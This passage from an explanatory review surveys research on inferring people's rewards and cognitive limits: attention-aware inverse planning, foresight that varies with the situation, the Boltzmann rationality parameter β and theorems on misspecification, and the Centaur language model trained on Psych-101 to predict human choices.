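In the four-in-a-row model, lapses of attention are random. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, instead assume that people decide what to notice. Their model builds on Ho and others' theory of "value-guided construal", in which people plan with a simplified picture of the scene that leaves out whatever doesn't seem worth the mental effort. The model subtracts one point for each object a person keeps in mind, so an object is worth noticing only if it improves the plan by more than that. Banerjee and colleagues add a bias λ for each kind of object, which can come from experience. For example, a driver from southern California may habitually ignore ice.

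Suppose noticing one ice patch would save a driver 5 points on average, and noticing another, next to some parked cars, would save her 40. With λ = −10 for ice, the first patch has a net value of 5 − 1 − 10, or −6, and the second has a net value of 29. The model uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 to turn these values into probabilities, so the driver almost never notices the first patch and almost always notices the second. At λ = −100 she notices neither. Once she has chosen what to notice, she plans perfectly for the scene she has in mind.

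Banerjee and colleagues showed that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can produce a wrong model of a driver who tends not to notice ice. They simulated a driver with a moderate bias of this kind and recorded 100 of her drives. They then fitted a model that assumed she saw everything, estimating β and the rate of random actions, as well as how much she discounts the future and how much she likes driving on ice between traffic cones. The fitted model was noisier than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also crossed mainly one of two ice patches, whereas the driver crossed both about equally often.

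All the drivers whose biases this study inferred were simulated. The more realistic tests used ten scenes recorded on real roads for the Waymo Open Dataset. The other cars followed their recorded paths, but a program drove the car whose biases had to be inferred. The study therefore does not show whether the method predicts people better than a baseline would. Banerjee and colleagues call testing the method on human behaviour an important next step.

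### Foresight that changes with the situation

How far people look ahead may also change from moment to moment. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a study of about 12.5 million Lichess games in which players thought longer in positions where more thinking was more useful, and strong players did this more. The chess model by Jacob and colleagues can't represent this, because it draws a player's budget from the same distribution in every position.

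In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the depth of planning vary with the situation. Their program learns one reward function and several policies that share it. Each policy learns from the rewards over a fixed number of steps and a rough estimate of the rewards after that. A separate network, the router, weights the policies according to the current situation. The program learns the reward function by being trained to produce behaviour that another network can't distinguish from human behaviour.

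The data came from 52 people who guided a pedestrian across busy roads in a simulator and 47 people who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. The main baseline, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), assumes that people choose actions by the Boltzmann formula and count all future rewards. Kim and colleagues tested the models on 8 of the 40 road maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios, which they had not used for fitting. These were new environments of the same kind, with the same people.

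| Model | Pedestrian, correct | Pedestrian, cross-entropy | Motorway, correct | Motorway, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |
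| Rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 1.17 | 79.4% | 0.67 |

The new model predicted about 10 percentage points more actions than standard AIRL in the pedestrian task and 9 more on the motorway. In the pedestrian task, most of the gain came from simply limiting foresight. Letting foresight vary with the situation added 3 points over the next-best version in that task and about 4 on the motorway. The version in which foresight varies only between episodes has the same number of parameters, so extra flexibility alone can't explain these 3- and 4-point gains.

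The new model's cross-entropy is barely better than the 1.61 that comes from guessing evenly among the five actions. Standard AIRL does far worse than the new model because it gives almost no probability to many of the actions people took. A lower β would make AIRL's predictions less extreme, which could remove much of that gap without changing the action it ranks first. The percentage of correct predictions is therefore a fairer way to compare the two models. Behaviour cloning predicted people better than every model that learned a reward, and on the motorway even a simple rule did about as well as cloning.

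### Whether the inferred limits are real

A model with budgets, biases or depths has more free parameters than one with a single β, so it can fit people's choices better even if it doesn't describe how they think. Tests on held-out choices guard against fitting chance patterns, but they don't show that a parameter called "depth" measures how far ahead people plan. A basic check is to simulate people with known parameters and see whether the fitting program recovers those parameters.

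Van Opheusden and colleagues report that their program passes this check, and that it can separate planning depth from the pattern weights. They also tried to change planning depth by giving 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. The estimated depth rose with the time allowed, as it should if it measures thinking, but people didn't play better with more time. According to the fitted model, this was because they also overlooked more patterns, which is odd for players under less time pressure.

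How far ahead people plan is less certain. The model estimates four to six moves, more than people report and more than earlier studies found. The estimates are lower if the model includes a rule that stops the search once the decision is unlikely to change, but when that rule should take effect can't be determined from people's choices. The estimated depth still increased with practice under a range of stopping rules.

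For the other models the check gave mixed results or covered only part of the model:

- Jacob and colleagues recovered budgets in the simulated mazes but report no such test for chess. There, a longer search and a weaker reliance on first impressions both shift the choice towards what the search found, so one can partly imitate the other. Stronger players showed both.
- Banerjee and colleagues recovered biases about ice and cones well, but not biases about parked cars. Hitting a parked car costs 100 points, so simulated drivers notice these cars whatever their bias, and their behaviour gives little away.
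- Kim and colleagues could recover the order of participants by how much their depth changed near a vehicle (a correlation of 0.90), as long as the policies stayed fixed. When they retrained the whole model on the motorway data from different random starting points, this measure was only weakly reproducible (0.17–0.28).

Kim and colleagues also compared inferred depth with questionnaire answers. People whose depth varied more reported less anxiety, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer significant after allowing for how well people had scored. More impulsive people shifted towards shallower policies near a vehicle in the pedestrian task and towards deeper ones on the motorway, but only the motorway result was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues interpret both shifts as stronger versions of what most participants did, but their opposite directions make it harder to treat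 the measure as a stable trait.

Even perfect recovery shows only that the program works if the model is true. A driver who takes a detour through a familiar junction might not look far enough ahead to see the shorter road, might not have noticed it, or might like the detour. She might also be combining routes she already knows, as in the model by Cundy and Filan. On a single map, all of these explanations can predict the same path.

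Richer models also take more computing. Kim and colleagues' model needs 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time per round of training as standard AIRL. In Cundy and Filan's model, the program has to consider every way of dividing a path into familiar pieces. With *m* landmarks, each reachable from *n* places, there can be *n*ᵐ ways, or 100,000 for five landmarks and ten places.

A search depth estimated from experienced players may not apply to beginners or to a different game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares two models of how people think about games they have never played. The "Expert Gamer" uses the search from the four-in-a-row study, including the average search length estimated from people who had played for hours, and looks about five moves ahead. The "Intuitive Gamer" searches less deeply and judges positions more simply, which matches the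 "fast and flat simulation" in the paper's title.

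## Inferring rewards from imperfect demonstrations

An observer who misjudges how far ahead someone plans can also misjudge what she wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in a small grid with one reward at the top and one at the bottom. A simulated person who plans at most four steps ahead can see only the reward at the bottom, so she goes there. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the bottom reward can't be worth much less than the top one.

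Suppose the near reward is worth 1 point, and the observer thinks the far one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. It is really worth 4, but the woman never looks that far and always goes to the near one. At β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives this choice a 73% chance if the far reward is worth 0 and a 5% chance if it is worth 4. The table shows the observer's odds that the far reward is worthless.

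| Trips to the near reward | Assumes β = 1 | Assumes a fitted β of 0.14 | Knows she plans four steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 15 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 240 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | over 700 billion to 1 | 18 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The observer who knows her limit learns nothing from her trips, because she would make the same ones either way. The observer who assumes β = 1 would have done better to ignore her behaviour.

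The observer with the fitted β first watched her do tasks with known rewards, in which one option was worth 3 points more than the other. She could see the better option 60% of the time, so she chose it 60% of the time, which corresponds to β = 0.14. With this lower β, the observer reaches the wrong conclusion more slowly but still reaches it, because the formula still treats her repeated errors as independent.

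### The case for a fitted β

Programs often use β = 1, or some other fixed number, for every task and every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue for keeping the Boltzmann model but measuring β, which would remove the need for a list of human biases if it works. They ask people to pursue a reward function that the program already knows, fit β to what people do, and then use that β to infer unknown rewards.

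The first test used simulated people in a 10-by-10 grid, where each of four colours had its own reward. The program fitted β to 20 pieces of feedback on known rewards. It then used five pieces of feedback to infer an unknown reward function from 1,000 candidates. The score was the share of achievable reward lost by acting on the inferred function, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than moving at random.

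When the simulated people really followed the Boltzmann formula, the fitted β did almost as well as the true one. Ghosal and colleagues then gave them three biases:

- Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards.
- People with an "extremal" bias cared about the best moment of an experience instead of the total.
- Optimistic or pessimistic people misjudged the chances of good outcomes.

Fitting β to demonstrations helped with the first two biases but not with optimism. For people who were both myopic and extremal, the loss was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between the fitted β and the correct model could be due to chance.

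Ghosal and colleagues also looked at why fitting sometimes fails. With optimistic people, the best β changed from one reward function to another, so a β measured on known rewards did not transfer well to others. When the bias was strong, no reward function made the Boltzmann model match their behaviour. With extremely myopic people, the model could match the behaviour closely, but about equally well with any of the candidate reward functions, so its accurate predictions did not show what people wanted.

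### Too high and too low

Overestimating β did the most harm in these simulations. Suppose someone picks an option that is 2 points worse than the best one. Under the true reward function, the Boltzmann formula gives this choice a probability of at most e^(−2β), which is 14% at β = 1 but only about 1 in 22,000 at β = 5. A program that assumes too high a β can therefore nearly rule out the true reward function after a single mistake.

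Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a low β, and offer a proof that this does no harm when the person is perfect. According to the proof, the true reward function makes such a person's choices at least as likely as any other function does, whatever β the program assumes. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose someone chooses an apple, worth 1 to them, over a pear worth 0.9. At β = 1, these values give the choice a probability of 52%, while values of 1 and 0 give it 73%, so the program would favor the wrong values.

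The simulations fit this correction. Setting β too low hardly affected how well the program could act on the inferred reward, but it increased the error in the reward values themselves. A low β is therefore a safe choice for finding the better option, but less safe for estimating how much better that option is.

Setting β too low also causes problems when a program can choose which questions to ask. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were very noisy in demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very reliable in comparisons (β = 10). With β set to 1 for both types of feedback, the program underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons and chose worse questions.

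Even when people are equally noisy in demonstrations and comparisons, which of the two reveals more about the reward depends on β. Demonstrations reveal more when people are reliable, because each one is a choice among a huge number of paths. When people are noisy, comparisons are better, because the program can pick two paths that differ in an informative way, whereas a noisy demonstration is likely to follow a path that reveals little about the reward.

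### Seven people and slippery controls

Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were shown on the screen as a number for each colour.

The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult. The game ran at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if a participant pressed nothing. When comparing paths, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

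The program inferred each reward function using a β fitted to the same person's feedback on the other four reward functions. Compared with β = 1, this significantly improved inference from demonstrations (*p* = 0.02) but not from comparisons (*p* = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The improvement was clearest when the program could choose between the two kinds of feedback (*p* = 0.0001).

These *p*-values come from 35 trials, five for each person. The trials are not independent, because those from the same person share that person's skill and much of the data used to fit β. If we instead counted how many people fitting β helped, the result would be significant at the 5% level only if it helped all seven. If it helped six, *p* would be 0.125.

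Seven people are enough to reveal a large and consistent effect, and the result for chosen questions suggests there is one. But seven are too few to show how much β varies between people or to rule out a modest benefit for comparisons. The study also can't show that demonstrations are noisier in general, because only the demonstrations had slippery controls and time pressure, and everyone gave them first.

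The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline, which used a default β of 1. Because the effect of a given β depends on the units of reward, the same default might have done better or much worse in other units.

Still, the participants' errors were probably not independent random noise. Someone who reacts too slowly to a sliding marker will tend to keep overshooting. A fitted β helped anyway, which is some evidence from real people that it can absorb a systematic error.

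### When a bias reveals more

Chan and colleagues reach a less reassuring conclusion about the Boltzmann model, using only simulated people. They give two reasons for not recruiting real ones. First, an experimenter can't assign someone a particular bias, since people have a mixture of biases, including some that nobody has discovered. Second, nobody knows a person's true reward function, so experimenters can't check whether the inferred one is right. They could estimate the true one from the person's behaviour or answers, but a wrong assumption about biases could distort that estimate too. Ghosal and colleagues avoid the second problem by telling participants what to aim for, which works only if participants accept the aim.

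Chan and colleagues simulated biases by changing parts of the equation a perfect planner uses to value each state. They found that a biased person can reveal more about her rewards than a perfectly rational one, provided the program inferring them knows the bias exactly. In one grid, a large reward lies beyond a hole and a small one lies nearby. A rational person takes the detour to the large reward whether the small one is worth 1 point or nothing. A person who plans five steps ahead goes to the small reward only if it is worth 1 point, so the program can infer its value from her path.

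The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two cars under all four, so the program learned almost nothing about which one was true. The program's cross-entropy on the true reward function was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, it sometimes overtook by leaving the road, but only when its reward function gave enough weight to speed. This difference in behavior lowered the cross-entropy to 0.690.

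In 20 randomly generated problems, all but one of the biases had some setting at which inferring rewards worked better than it did with a rational person. Many other settings made inference worse, and nothing suggests that real people's biases have the helpful strength.

The program's inferences became much worse when it assumed that these biased people were Boltzmann-rational, and were sometimes worse than making no inference at all. Chan and colleagues' program used a fixed β of 10 in this comparison, which may explain why the result seems to contradict Ghosal and colleagues. A program with β = 0 ignores the evidence and keeps its initial beliefs, so a low enough β can always avoid doing much worse than making no inference. The result is therefore strong evidence against using a high, untested β, but weaker evidence against using a fitted one.

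Chan and colleagues also found that a rough model of the bias may be enough. A program that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A program could do better even if it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as heavy discounting instead of a limited number of planning steps.

### What the theorems guarantee

Simulations test only the biases that researchers include. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which departures from the Boltzmann model are harmless. Their theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, unlimited data, and a person who takes every action at least occasionally. It also assumes that the program has correct information about what each action does and how much the person discounts the future.

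Under these conditions, a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to find the optimal behaviour if and only if, in every state, the actions the person takes most often are exactly the best ones.

This condition allows many errors that the Boltzmann formula does not predict. Someone who presses a random key one time in ten, whatever the stakes, satisfies it. The woman who never looks far enough ahead violates it, because the action she takes most often is wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the environment where the program observed the person. A program that learned her rewards in one town might get the best route wrong in another.

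A second theorem in the same paper shows that assuming the wrong β does not change the ranking of policies, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. This did not hold in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, because the program had five pieces of feedback instead of unlimited data. The researchers had also fixed the overall size of the candidate reward functions, so rescaling could not compensate for a wrong β.

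Neither theorem covers a model that is only slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, connect the size of the modelling error to the size of the error in the inferred reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here θ\* is the list of numbers that defines the true reward function, and θ̃ is the list the program infers. On the right, π\* is the person's real policy and π̃ is the assumed one. The divergence between them, D_KL, is the model's cross-entropy minus the lowest cross-entropy any model could achieve for this person, averaged over the states she visits. The theorem links cross-entropy, the usual score for predicting people, to the accuracy of the inferred reward. If a better model halves the excess cross-entropy, the limit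 on the squared error also halves.

The theorem requires the data to single out one best reward function. It also requires both policies to be "strongly log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards, at a rate of at least *c*, as the reward numbers change. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as some reward rises, it can't become more likely again as that reward rises further. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan give a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails. The limit can also be too loose to be useful when *c* is small.

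The paper proves that, without the second condition, a tiny modelling error can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person who differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. When actions can take any value in a range, this difference barely changes the overall probabilities. The paper describes this case as contrived and unlikely in practice.

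Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that if a program assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, then for some reward functions it can learn a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

For example, suppose a person discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99, but the program uses 0.98. The program might infer that she gets 980 points for entering a café and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.98, the later loss counts as 980, so the two cancel, and this reward function fits her behaviour as well as one in which the café is worth nothing. At her real discount factor, the loss counts as 990, so each visit is worth -10 points. Scaling up the bonus and penalty together would increase this error without limit and leave the fit unchanged.

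In contrast, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove that a small error in the discount factor causes only a small difference between the two policies and therefore, under their conditions, a small error in the reward. The disagreement comes largely from which reward functions the program may choose. A program that can set a separate reward for every move can invent cancelling bonuses like the café's, but one that can set only one reward per colour usually can't. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions may help, but note that the true reward function must then be among those allowed.

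They also object to measuring the error by the squared distance between lists of numbers. If one reward function gives a path +0.01 and another −0.01, the distance is tiny, but the two lead to opposite behaviour.

### Ten people landing a spacecraft

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan checked their result with Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's horizontal position. The ten people who played tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumes good play could mistake where they crashed for where they were trying to land.

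The researchers pooled all the recordings and used behaviour cloning to train a single policy, which they treated as "the human". They gave the program a series of models, each a mixture of near-perfect play and the cloned policy. As the share of the cloned policy grew, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, and small modelling errors never led to large errors in the inferred reward.

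This is encouraging, but the demonstrations came from a policy cloned from recordings of people, rather than directly from people. Pooling the recordings removes habits that differ from person to person. The better models were also better by construction, because they contained more of the cloned policy. A researcher who adds, say, a limit on planning to a model has no guarantee that the change will make it more accurate.

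In another test, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan stopped a program's training early to simulate a demonstrator who was still learning the game. The less trained the demonstrator was, the further its behaviour was from the assumed model and the larger the error in the inferred reward. No people took part in this test, and a half-trained program may make different mistakes from a human beginner.

### Learning the bias from examples

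If choosing the right bias by hand is too hard, a program could try to learn it. The program can't separate reward from error using behaviour alone, so it needs some examples where the reward is known.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method of this kind by Shah and others (2019). The method trains a neural network, built to resemble a planning procedure, to predict a person's policy from a known reward function. Given a policy whose reward is unknown, it then searches for the reward function that makes the network reproduce that policy. Shah and others tested it on simulated people in small grids. According to Chan and colleagues, the benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality was very limited, which Shah and others attributed to the network being less reliable than exact planning.

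Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of the person. One part of the network condenses a set of recorded movements into a short summary of the task. Another part uses this summary to predict the reward in a given state. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the squared error on states with known rewards.

This method can get useful information from a consistent mistake. In one test, a simulated robot arm always reached towards a point offset from its goal, in the most extreme case the goal's mirror image. Assuming near-optimal behaviour would put the goal in the wrong place. With enough examples, a program can learn to reverse the error, and the rewards inferred this way were nearly as good as the true ones.

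In a harder task, the arm had to pick up and place an object, but the demonstrations only pointed towards the target. Robots trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true rewards. Robots trained to imitate the demonstrations made no progress. On the grid problems by Shah and others, a version of the method did at least as well as theirs with every type of simulated person.

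Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, their method approaches the best inference the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as behaviour in training. A program trained on people who aim too far left would misread someone who aims too far right, and nothing would indicate the error.

Scripts generated all the robot demonstrations, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work with people. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations each, or 128,000 in total. If each participant gave 25 demonstrations, as in Ghosal and colleagues' study, collecting that many would take more than 5,000 participants.

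Simpler tasks need less data. When the arm only had to reach a goal, 80 tasks with 1,000 labelled states each were enough to cover 79% of the distance, even though the demonstrations circled the wrong place. The same amount of data gave only 27% when the arm had to pick up and place an object. When the labelled states did not cover everything a robot might do, the program sometimes inferred high rewards for useless behaviour, and robots trained on those rewards exploited the mistake.

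## One model for many tasks and many people

A model can fit one task even if it makes a false assumption, because its free parameters can compensate. Suppose people pick the better of two options 73% of the time when it is worth 1 point more than the other. The Boltzmann formula fits this with β = 1. A model in which people guess at random 54% of the time and otherwise always pick the better option fits equally well, and more choices of the same kind could not distinguish the two models. But when the better option is worth 3 points more, the Boltzmann formula predicts that people will pick it 95% of the time, while the guessing model still predicts 73%.

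A new test can change the environment, the task or the people. Suppose a program has recorded the woman who walks the long way to work. If it learned that she turns left at the church, it can predict tomorrow's walk, but not her walks after she moves to another town, which is a new environment for the same task. If it learned that she avoids hills, it may still predict her walks there, but not what she will order for lunch, which is a new task. It may also fail to predict the walks of her neighbour, a new person, who may like hills.

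Kim and colleagues tested their models in new environments, on road maps that were not used to fit them. The gambling networks did badly when tested on new people, online workers instead of laboratory students. Tests on new tasks are rarer, because a formula for the value of a gamble can't predict how people will do on a memory test. A language model can at least produce a prediction for any experiment that can be described in words.

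### Psych-101 and Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues turned the records of 160 psychology experiments into text for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each entry covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. The experiments mostly concern learning and decision-making.

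Binz and colleagues then trained a language model, which they called Centaur, on these entries. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained on ordinary text. They left those parameters unchanged, added new ones (0.15% of the total), and adjusted these so that the model gave a higher probability to the choices people had made. This is behaviour cloning on a very large scale, with no reward function and no β.

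For comparison, they used 14 existing cognitive and statistical models, each suited to particular tasks. For gambles they used a version of prospect theory. For tasks in which people learn from rewards, they used models such as Rescorla–Wagner, which moves the value *V* of the chosen option part of the way towards each reward *r*:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The Boltzmann formula then turns the values into choice probabilities. Suppose two options both start at 0.5, with α = 0.5 and β = 2.5. If the first option gives a reward of 1, its value rises to 0.75, and the model predicts that the person will choose it again 65% of the time.

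The table shows the average cross-entropy in four tests.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

### New people in familiar experiments

In the first test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Centaur's cross-entropy was 0.44, which means it typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur predicted better in all but one of the 38 tasks that remained after studies using the same task were merged. Some critics were therefore not quite right to say that it predicted better in 159 of 160 separate comparisons.

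Part of the margin may come from how Binz and colleagues fitted the cognitive models. They gave each model one set of parameters for everyone, so a person who guessed a lot got the same β as a careful one. Centaur also had one set of parameters, but before each prediction it received everything the person had done so far in the session, so it could adjust to that person.

Such adjustment can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose half of the participants choose the better option 95% of the time and the other half guess. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone does best by predicting 72.5%, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.59. A model that predicts 95% for the first group and 50% for the second scores 0.45. The difference of 0.14 is slightly more than Centaur's average lead over the cognitive models.

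In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that psychologists usually fit these models to each participant separately and test them on that person's remaining choices. Binz and colleagues' approach is reasonable for predicting new participants, but it doesn't show how well a cognitive model would predict someone once it had some data on them.

### New experiments

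The second test used the two-step task. In the standard version, a participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and looks for treasure there. Suppose someone picks ship A, which usually flies to the red planet. This time it goes to the blue planet, and she finds treasure. If she repeats whatever choice led to treasure, she will pick ship A again, but if she plans ahead, she will pick ship B, because it usually flies to the blue planet.

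Psych-101 includes a spaceship version of this task, and the test used a magic-carpet version. The cognitive model, which mixes planning with simple repetition, kept the parameters Binz and colleagues fitted to a spaceship experiment. Guessing between two options scores 0.69. If Centaur's 0.51 is close to the lowest achievable score, the cognitive model was about 45% complete.

In the third test, people chose repeatedly among three options with uncertain rewards. Psych-101 includes similar tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The cognitive model scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 of random guessing. Its parameters came from a two-option experiment called the horizon task. The right β depends on the scale of the rewards and the difficulty of the choices, so the poor score may be due more to transferring β than to the model itself.

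The logical reasoning test was the furthest from the training data, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept such problems out of Psych-101. Training on Psych-101 still improved Llama's predictions on this test. However, they had no cognitive model to compare it with, because none of the experiments in Psych-101 was similar enough to fit one.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on six more kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. They report that it predicted people's behavior well in all of them, while smaller models and models without the extra training did so less consistently.

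### Whether Centaur uses the description of the task

Good predictions don't show that a model uses the information people used. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding removed or changed parts of the text in the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. They tested three conditions:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the sequence of keys the person had pressed.
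- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J at every choice.

Centaur still predicted people's behavior better than the cognitive models did in all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced. When it was given only the sequence of keys, it predicted better in two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the answers and doesn't understand the instructions.

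The first condition is weak evidence for this conclusion, because the remaining text often reveals the task. In one of the four, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens. Without the instructions, the text still includes how leafy each tree was, whether the participant planted it, and how many points they won or missed. A reader could work out the participant's goal from a few dozen such lines.

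The false instruction is harder to interpret. A person told to choose J every time would presumably do so, and a model of that person should predict J. But the text also contained the choices of real participants, who had never seen the order and often pressed the other key. After several such choices, the best prediction is that the person will keep ignoring the order. Centaur's training rewarded it for predicting people's choices, not for obeying instructions.

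The condition with only key presses is more informative because it shows that in some tasks a person's earlier choices predict the next one better than the cognitive model does with full information. These patterns could be habits, which a model with independent errors treats as noise, or they could be sensible, since someone who has found the best-paying option should keep choosing it.

Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than in any of the three conditions, so it does use the rest of the text. Xie and Zhu had raised a similar objection in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also after testing four experiments.

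In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader test on smaller models they had trained on Psych-101. In 27 experiments, they kept the form of the sentences but replaced the details of what people saw and what happened with generic words. The models lost 75.7% of what they had gained from training and predicted worse than chance. If earlier choices were enough to predict what people did, removing these details should have made little difference.

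The replacement text was also unlike anything in the training data, which may have caused some of the loss. But Oh and Gobet found other evidence that the models use the structure of a task. When they shuffled the trials, predictions stayed the same in a task with independent trials and changed in one where earlier responses determined what came next.

### Predicting one choice and producing a whole session

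In its main tests, Centaur always received a real person's history before predicting their next choice, which can hide serious errors. Suppose a participant chooses option 1 for 55 trials, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and chooses option 2 for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 of the 99 later choices right. If it assigns 99% probability to a repeat, its cross-entropy is about 0.06, close to perfect. But when it generates its own choices, it switches at random about once in a hundred trials, whether or not the option has stopped giving rewards.

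Namazova and colleagues tested how well Centaur predicted choices and how it behaved when playing by itself. In a task where the better of two options changed after 50 trials, Centaur predicted individual choices better than Llama did, but these choices came from a simulated Rescorla–Wagner learner rather than from people. When playing by itself, Centaur adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it kept choosing the old option to the end. Llama behaved more like the simulated learner when it played by itself.

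The horizon task tests whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Participants first make four choices that the experimenter dictates, then one or six free ones. Trying the less familiar option makes more sense with six choices left, because participants can use what they learn in later choices. People do explore more in that case, but Namazova and colleagues found no such effect in Centaur's own choices.

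Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored about as much to gain information. Similar earnings are weak evidence of similar behavior, since different strategies can earn the same amount. The two groups may disagree about exploration because they measured it differently. Binz and colleagues estimated a bonus for information by fitting a model to the simulated choices, while Namazova and colleagues compared how often Centaur chose the better option when it had one choice left and when it had six.

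In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to discover a rule for matching cards, such as matching by colour, and notice when it changes. Psych-101 did not include this task. A model designed for the task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and produced more human-like errors. Centaur kept following old rules, and abandoned correct ones, far more often than people did.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how 175 people, Centaur and four general-purpose language models choose their own goals. In the game it used, a player picks one of six potions and then tries to find its recipe. People gradually explored different potions, and no two explored in quite the same way. Most of the models either kept making one potion they had already solved or performed surprisingly badly,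 and repeated runs of the same model were much alike. None of the five models fully matched human behaviour.

Molinaro and colleagues also changed the game's story, replacing the potions with acrobatic moves in one version and invented words in another. They then tested the models on a separate task from an earlier study. They report that their conclusions held across these settings.

Some failures involve abilities no person has. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people commonly recall about seven.

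A possible remedy is to let a model make a whole sequence of choices by itself and score that sequence. It will usually differ from any recorded one, so there may be no human choices to compare it with. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT*, address this by training a separate neural network on human choices in each of 25 tasks, with data from more than 500 people per task. The network estimates how likely a person would be to make the model's choice after the same history. The scores therefore depend on the network being accurate for histories that few or no people produced.

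In their tests, giving a language model a memory raised its score, but mainly because its choices became more predictable. Average log probability rewards a model for always making the most common human choice, even though people vary.

### Smaller models and unfamiliar tasks

Oh and Gobet also asked how much of Centaur's success depends on its size. They trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101, and made their own copy of Centaur for comparison. They averaged the scores over 38 tasks, so their numbers are not comparable with the 0.44 that Binz and colleagues reported.

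Model size made little difference to predictions for new people in familiar experiments. Eight of the models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and the copy of Centaur scored 0.524. Training on human choices improved the smallest of the eight from 0.731 to 0.528. A model from the same family with more than twenty times as many parameters scored only 0.019 better than that.

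More data of the same kind would also add little. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the training data, the largest model improved by 0.016, then 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. They suggest that such models could be used to estimate the best achievable prediction, which would show how much a simpler theory could improve.

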